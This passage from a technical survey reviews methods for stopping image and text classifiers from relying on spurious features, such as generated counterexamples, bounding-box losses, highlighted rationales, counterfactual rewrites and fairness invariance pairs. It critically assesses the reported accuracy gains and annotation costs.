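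Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, show the annotator an altered picture instead. A generative model changes a training image until the classifier gives a different answer. A *teacher*, who may be a person, compares the two versions to decide whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If only something irrelevant has changed, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with the original label. Otherwise it discards the picture. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can repeat.

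Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair, and the program edits a portrait of a blond woman to show a blond man. If the classifier answers "not blond", the teacher rejects that answer, and the training set gains a portrait of a blond man labelled "blond". The two portraits form an invariance pair, which the teacher found without first naming gender as the problem. However, training uses the new portrait as an ordinary example and does not compare it with the original.

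Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on artificial pictures of a square against a background, where the square's brightness determines the label and the background's brightness is the spurious feature:

- The human teacher looks at both pictures and decides.
- The oracle is another network, trained on data without the spurious correlation.
- The mask teacher checks whether the changes fall mainly inside the region that determines the label.
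- The random teacher accepts or discards each altered picture with equal probability.

After one cycle, the human, the oracle and the mask teacher had all improved the classifier, the oracle most of all. The random teacher reduced its performance to chance. Bender and colleagues show this comparison only as a chart, and don't report how many people took part, how many answers they gave or how long it took.

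The random teacher tests whether extra generated pictures help regardless of the feedback on them. Its failure rules this out for the square pictures. The comparison does not separate the value of the judgement from the value of correctly labelled new pictures, because random acceptance also creates wrong class labels. For example, if the square itself has become bright and the random teacher accepts the picture, the picture enters the training data as "dark". A stricter control would add the same number of correctly labelled pictures with randomly chosen backgrounds. The experiment also does not show how occasional mistakes affect a classifier, since a teacher who guesses every time is far worse than a careless annotator.

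The main results come mostly from the oracle, so they are evidence about a simulated teacher. With 1,000 training images, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares and from 72.7% to 79.1% on blond hair. In a real laboratory task, the classifier had to tell two stages of ovarian follicles apart by their cell layers, but it could get most of the images right from the follicle's size, another feature that a saliency map cannot display. Accuracy on this task rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

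An oracle requires data without the spurious correlation, and anyone who had such data could train the classifier on them directly, so in practice a person would have to replace the oracle. Giving one verdict on each of 1,000 images would take about 75 minutes per cycle at the speed that Xuan and colleagues measured. It would probably take longer here, because each verdict requires comparing two pictures.

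The teacher's verdicts can also help to choose between models. Bender and colleagues generate altered versions of the validation images and keep the model with the largest share of changes that the teacher judges to be genuine. Unlike the searches that set IPG's parameters, this needs no group labels, but each candidate model requires new verdicts.

The usefulness of the teacher's verdicts depends on the quality of the generated images. Bender and colleagues replaced their image generator with each of three older ones, while the teacher's knowledge stayed the same. Two of them left accuracy on the squares at 51.1%, and none of the three improved accuracy on tissue images from different hospitals.

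### Boxes and masks that stand in for annotators

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* tests the effect of sparse or crude annotation, using the boxes that come with PASCAL VOC and COCO, two datasets of everyday scenes. Its main proposal is the *Energy loss*, which rewards the network for the fraction of positive attribution that lies inside the box. If 6 units of positive attribution fall on a bird, 1 on the scenery inside its box and 3 outside the box, the fraction is 0.7.

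If a careless annotator draws a larger box that includes another 2 units of scenery, the fraction rises to 0.9. The Energy loss then has less to correct, but it does not push the network towards the scenery. An older loss compares the map with the box pixel by pixel and rewards equally high attribution everywhere inside, so a loose box trains the network to use the background it contains. This is why the Energy loss tolerates coarse boxes better. In the experiments, it was robust both to coarse boxes and to having boxes for only 1% of the images. The smiling task, where the boxes included hair, showed the limit of this tolerance.

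Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six interactive methods in which the model explains a prediction and a user is meant to correct the explanation. No users took part in the comparison, and the corrections were masks of a confounder that the researchers already knew. One such confounder was a corner square whose shade matches the class in the training images but not in the test images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

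| Method | What it does with the mask | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR | penalises input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | penalises a coarser saliency map | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | penalises an attribution based on influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | penalises a decomposition of the output | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
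| HINT | rewards attention to the right region | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| CE | adds altered examples to the data | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

Without the squares, ordinary training reaches 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing, so the best methods removed essentially all the damage. HINT did not improve accuracy on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues point out that rewarding attention to the right region does not stop the network from also using the corner. Yes answers did help in Lee and colleagues' study, but there the penalty for approved maps acts on attention outside the approved region.

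On skin lesions, no method improved accuracy, even though RRR-G cut the attribution on the confounder from 35.2% to 0.9%, as measured by the kind of saliency map it uses. Average accuracy may hide a gain, because SLIM's improvement on skin lesions was much larger in the worst group than overall. On digits, RRR reduced the attribution on the square to zero as measured by input gradients, which it penalises, but another attribution method, LIME, still assigned the square 32.1%, down from 59.8%. An annotator who saw only the gradients would have approved a model that might still have been using the square.

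Because Friedrich and colleagues used masks in place of users, these results leave out human mistakes. Such mistakes may follow a pattern, for instance if many annotators share the same wrong belief about which part of a bird identifies it.

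## Text studies with highlighted words and rewritten sentences

Text classifiers also learn spurious features. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reports that linear classifiers trained on reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive, though both words name film genres.

An annotator can help correct this by highlighting the words that justify a review's label. The highlight implies that the other words could change without affecting the label. If a program replaces some of those other words, the original and edited reviews form an invariance pair.

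Treating every unmarked word as irrelevant produces false judgements when the annotator highlights only part of the evidence. One large collection of highlights, e-SNLI, is for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) point out in *REFER* that e-SNLI's guidelines often allowed annotators to highlight just one piece of evidence.

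A person can also rewrite a text with as few changes as possible so that its label changes. Unlike an invariance pair, the two versions should receive different answers. A method such as IPG or GRIT would learn from such a pair to ignore the words that express the sentiment. The rewrite gives only indirect information about which words are irrelevant. Someone who turns a negative horror review into a positive one leaves "horror" in place, so it appears once with each label and no longer predicts either. Researchers usually add such rewrites to the training data as ordinary labelled examples.

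### Small sets of highlighted reviews

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, trained the language model RoBERTa on 50 IMDb film reviews with highlighted words. They generated seven new versions of each review by replacing 5% of the words outside the highlights with a language model's suggestions. They tested the classifier on IMDb and four other sources: tweets, film-review snippets (SST-2), Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews.

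In a second experiment, they added 50 reviews that the model was uncertain about and had annotators check which words it relied on. If the model relied on an irrelevant phrase, they replaced that phrase in new versions of the review. If it overlooked a relevant phrase, they added the sentence containing it as a separate example. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | IMDb | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
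|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50, plus 350 versions with any words replaced | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50, plus 350 versions with unmarked words replaced | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 100 reviews | 88.6 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| 100, plus 700 examples from annotators' corrections | 90.8 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
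| 1,707, plus 1,707 rewrites by people | 92.7 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 |

The second row is the control for the highlights, since it uses the same number of altered reviews but ignores what the annotators marked. Averaged over the four new sources, accuracy was 84.4% with 50 reviews, 84.9% with random replacement and 86.2% with replacement outside the highlights. The highlights therefore account for about 1.3 of the 1.8 points gained. Accuracy was higher with the highlights than with the control on all four sources, but the results vary a good deal over the ten runs, and if the runs are independent, none of the four differences is as large as twice its standard error.

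Lu and colleagues emphasise that their method can match or beat training on all 1,707 reviews. Much of this result comes from the tweets, where training on 50 reviews without highlights already beats training on the full set by six points. On the other new sources, 50 highlighted reviews and 1,707 plain ones both give an average accuracy of about 88.1%. The highlighted set is far smaller, but 50 plain reviews average 86.8%, so most of the accuracy does not depend on the highlights.

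The highlights were also cleaner than a typical annotator would provide. Lu and colleagues inspected them, rejected those in 10.6% of the negative reviews and 7.6% of the positive ones, and had these reviews annotated again until all the authors approved.

*Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) used 100 labelled texts per class, all with highlights, on five tasks. A teacher model learns to predict both the label and the highlight. It then labels and highlights a larger set of unannotated texts, and a student model trains on these, with more weight on the teacher's more confident predictions. The student becomes the next teacher, and the process repeats.

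The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 61 with labels alone, 62 when the model also learned the highlights, and 66 with the full method, which added self-training on unannotated texts. The comparison does not include self-training without highlights, so it is unclear how much the highlights contributed to the final four-point gain. Bhat and colleagues tested on texts from the same datasets as the training texts, so their results concern learning from few labels and do not show whether the model stopped using spurious features.

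Ghasemi Madani and Minervini varied the share of training examples with highlights from 0.1% to 100%. Their method, REFER, jointly trains one network to select important words and another to classify the text. When half the examples had highlights, the selected words matched human highlights about as well as when all of them did. Classification accuracy fell as the share grew. They did not test these models on other kinds of text, so the results don't show how many highlights are needed to overcome a spurious feature.

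With the full set of highlights, accuracy on out-of-distribution data was generally no better than without them. The highlight and explanation penalties lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 74.1% on MNLI, which covers a wider range of writing than the training sentences, and from 67.1% to 66.1% on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. The only improvement was from 76% to 78% on a set of 50 examples, or one more correct answer. The abstract nevertheless reports better accuracy on out-of-distribution data. The match between the selected words and human highlights did improve, from 0.25 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model can learn to select the right words without classifying new kinds of text more accurately.

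### Highlights across tasks and models

A broader comparison also gives mixed results. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on 14 tasks with a penalty on the difference between the model's attention and the highlighted words. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task (6 for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo). Each combination had only three runs, and the improvement was consistent in about ten combinations. Eight of the 14 tasks involve detecting whether a sentence contains a certain type of phrase or name, so their highlights come from existing grammatical or name labels and not from people explaining an answer.

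The clearest success was in recognising arguments about topics absent from training, where the penalty raised BERT's F1 score by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. One would expect this if BERT had been relying on topic words and the highlights discouraged it. But the two models that read only from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo, did not benefit on either familiar or unfamiliar topics.

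Kamp and colleagues also tried to predict which highlights would help. They measured *sufficiency*, the change in the model's confidence in the correct label when it sees only the highlighted words. The experiments did not show that highlights that suffice on their own are the most useful for training, so someone with a limited annotation budget cannot use this score to decide which highlights to collect.

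### Random words in the training text

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested whether the words people mark are the ones that help on new kinds of text. They start from a linear model with a relevant feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂ that share a hidden cause z:

x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + noise

Suppose z, u₁ and u₂ all have variance 1. A regression fitted to x₁ without noise gives x₂ no weight. If noise of variance s is added to x₁, the weights on x₁ and x₂ become 3/(3 + 2s) and s/(3 + 2s). At s = 3 both are 1/3, because x₂ provides information about z that the noise in x₁ hides. Adding noise of variance 3 to x₂ as well changes the weights to 0.375 and 0.125, so the relevant feature, x₁, again has the larger weight.

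According to the model, damaging the relevant words in a text should make a classifier depend more on spurious ones. To test this, the researchers replaced either the marked or the unmarked words in the training reviews with random words. In the first four rows of the table, the marked words are those that people changed when rewriting a review, and in the last four, they are those that people highlighted. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all the marked or all the unmarked words were replaced.

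| Classifier | Words replaced | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | changed in the rewrite | −11 | −28.7 |
| Support vector machine | all others | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | changed in the rewrite | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | all others | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Support vector machine | highlighted | −11 | −16.9 |
| Support vector machine | all others | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer | highlighted | −14 | −26.4 |
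| Longformer | all others | −17.3 | +3.9 |

On Yelp, losing the words that annotators marked always hurt accuracy more than losing the other words, although a review usually contains far fewer marked words. In two cases, accuracy rose when every unmarked word was randomized. Words chosen by a model's attention or by a saliency method did not show this pattern, which suggests that the annotators caught something these automatic methods missed.

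The noise in this experiment was in the text, and the human highlights remained correct, so the results do not show what happens when people highlight the wrong words. A test of faulty judgements would keep the reviews intact and move some of the highlights.

### The price of rewriting

Rewriting takes longer than highlighting. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, sampled 2,500 film reviews and had two workers on Mechanical Turk rewrite each one to reverse its sentiment. In the pilot studies, a rewrite took about five minutes. The researchers paid $0.65 per rewrite and spent $10,778.14 on the whole study.

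Lu and colleagues cite this as a cost of over $10,000 for revising 2,500 texts, but the total also covered rewriting 2,500 sentence pairs for natural language inference and having other workers check them. At $0.65 each, the 5,000 rewritten reviews would have cost $3,250, or $1.30 per original review.

Lu and colleagues' annotators took about 184 seconds to highlight a review, which was 1.6 times as fast as rewriting one. The claim that their approach is about 28 times as efficient is based on comparing 100 highlighted reviews with 1,707 rewritten ones. Most of that factor comes from using fewer reviews, and the table of their results shows that small sets did well on the new sources even without highlights.

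Two people editing the same review rarely make the same changes. On average, both editors changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks and 16.2% for the longest. There are many ways to make a bad review good, so two different rewrites can both be right, and a single rewrite shows only some of the words that matter.

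Rewrites clearly improved older models' accuracy on text from new sources. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues compared training on about 3,400 reviews, half of them rewrites, with training on the same number of original reviews. With the rewrites, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon, from 72.6% to 82.8% on tweets and from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp. Automatic rewrites did worse than human ones in every comparison, but the programs that produced them dated from 2017 to 2020, so this is weak evidence about rewriting by current language models.

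The advantage shrinks or disappears with the better-trained RoBERTa. Lu and colleagues found that adding 1,707 human rewrites to 1,707 reviews lowered its accuracy on tweets and Yelp and hardly changed it on SST-2 and Amazon. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found the same for natural language inference. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with rewrites and 59.7% with ordinary examples, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%, respectively. A stronger model may already have learned from ordinary text what the rewrites were supposed to teach it.

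### What the editors leave unchanged

Joshi and He trace the weak results to relevant features that the editors did not change. For example, the sentence "The two children are eating" follows from a description of two children eating pizza. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same while the label flips, so the classifier learns to ignore numbers even though they are relevant. In UrbanCars, by contrast, leaving a spurious feature out of the pairs allowed the classifier to keep using it.

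Their analysis of a linear model shows that training with the rewrites can increase error when editors change only some of the relevant features. If the relevant features together predict the label as strongly as the spurious ones, then under their assumptions the error is larger than without the rewrites when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total squared strength of the relevant ones.

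They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 rewrites of a single type. When the rewrites only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on new examples of that type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. On examples where the rewrite added or removed a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. Mixing more types of rewrite while keeping the total at 1,400 improved accuracy on MNLI.

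Making the rewrites more varied helped more than collecting more of them. On MNLI, rewrites beat an equal number of ordinary examples only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Joshi and He suggest that this is because additional ordinary examples keep introducing new relevant features, while editors keep making the same kinds of change.

The rewrites also made negation, a spurious feature, a better predictor of contradiction than it was in the original data, because workers often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". On MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training but 55.7% after training with the rewrites. Forbidding negation might not solve the problem, because annotators may find another shortcut, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns.

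Rewrites that keep the label can be incomplete too, even if the editor makes no mistake. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) adapt Veitch and colleagues' example of judging a product review's helpfulness regardless of the reviewer's sentiment. In their version, one reviewer in ten is sarcastic, sounding positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like.

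An editor who reads a positive review will probably assume the reviewer was sincere and write a negative version. Training on this pair makes the classifier treat positive and negative reviews alike. But the positive review could also have come from a sarcastic reviewer, who would have sounded neutral if they had liked the product. No pair includes that neutral version, so the classifier may still treat it differently from the other two. Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely context never enforces more invariance than considering all contexts, and sometimes enforces less. They suggest giving editors several plausible contexts. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often editors make such guesses or how much the guesses reduce accuracy.

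### Written explanations

A person can also explain a label in a sentence or two. This guidance is much looser, since an explanation of why an answer is right need not mention what is irrelevant. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six language models to give an answer followed by an explanation. Because the answer comes first, it doesn't have to depend on the explanation.

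The explanations tended to help when data were scarce. With 1,000 examples for natural language inference, they raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.0 points, from 73.8%, on test examples where spurious cues point to the wrong answer. When the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each was paired with a different example, accuracy fell by 2.5 points instead, so the benefit came from the content of the explanations and not just from the extra writing task.

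With more data, the effect often reversed. In the larger sets, which went up to 100,000 examples, explanations lowered accuracy on these hard examples for every model except BART-large. Larger models generally gained more, or lost less, than smaller ones of the same family. Results on multiple-choice questions were less regular and depended on the type of explanation. Explaining why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7.

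### Disagreement over equal treatment

Whether two sentences that mention different groups of people deserve the same treatment is a less clearly defined question than which words in a film review show its sentiment. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to answer it for a classifier that detects toxic comments. A "yes" makes the two sentences an invariance pair.

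The researchers generated candidate pairs by swapping words from lists, by training a model to replace mentions of one group with another, and by instructing GPT-3 to rewrite the sentence. These methods can produce false judgements. Swapping "white" for "black" turns "white house" into "black house", a change unrelated to fairness. A comment complaining that a film is "so old" may not be toxic, but the same comment with "gay" in place of "old" clearly is, so the two should not get the same score.

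Workers judged that more than 75% of the proposed pairs deserved equal treatment, so up to a quarter of the automatic pairs may have been false judgements by the workers' standard. The percentage measures how often workers endorsed the pairs, not how often they agreed with one another.

To avoid paying for a verdict on every pair, Dorner and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the workers' answers. They repeatedly had workers judge the 1,000 pairs about which it was least certain and retrained it with the new verdicts. They then used it to filter the remaining candidates and trained the toxicity classifier with a prediction consistency penalty on the pairs that passed. Any error in the filter becomes a false judgement in training, and the filter can apply a view shared by most of the workers to thousands of pairs that nobody has seen.

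When workers disagreed about a pair, the researchers evaluated the filter against the majority vote. This is reasonable if the minority misread the sentences, but people can understand a pair and still disagree about what is fair. What is fair also depends on where the classifier is used. Dorner and colleagues note that two biographies differing only in gender may deserve equal treatment in a professional setting but not on a dating site.

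For highlights, training on every word that at least one annotator marked may work better than training only on the words they all marked. It mostly gave better results when Kamp and colleagues compared the two on HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A word that only some annotators marked may be real evidence that the others overlooked. The same rule would be risky for pairs, because one worker's approval would be enough to make the classifier ignore a difference that everyone else considered important.
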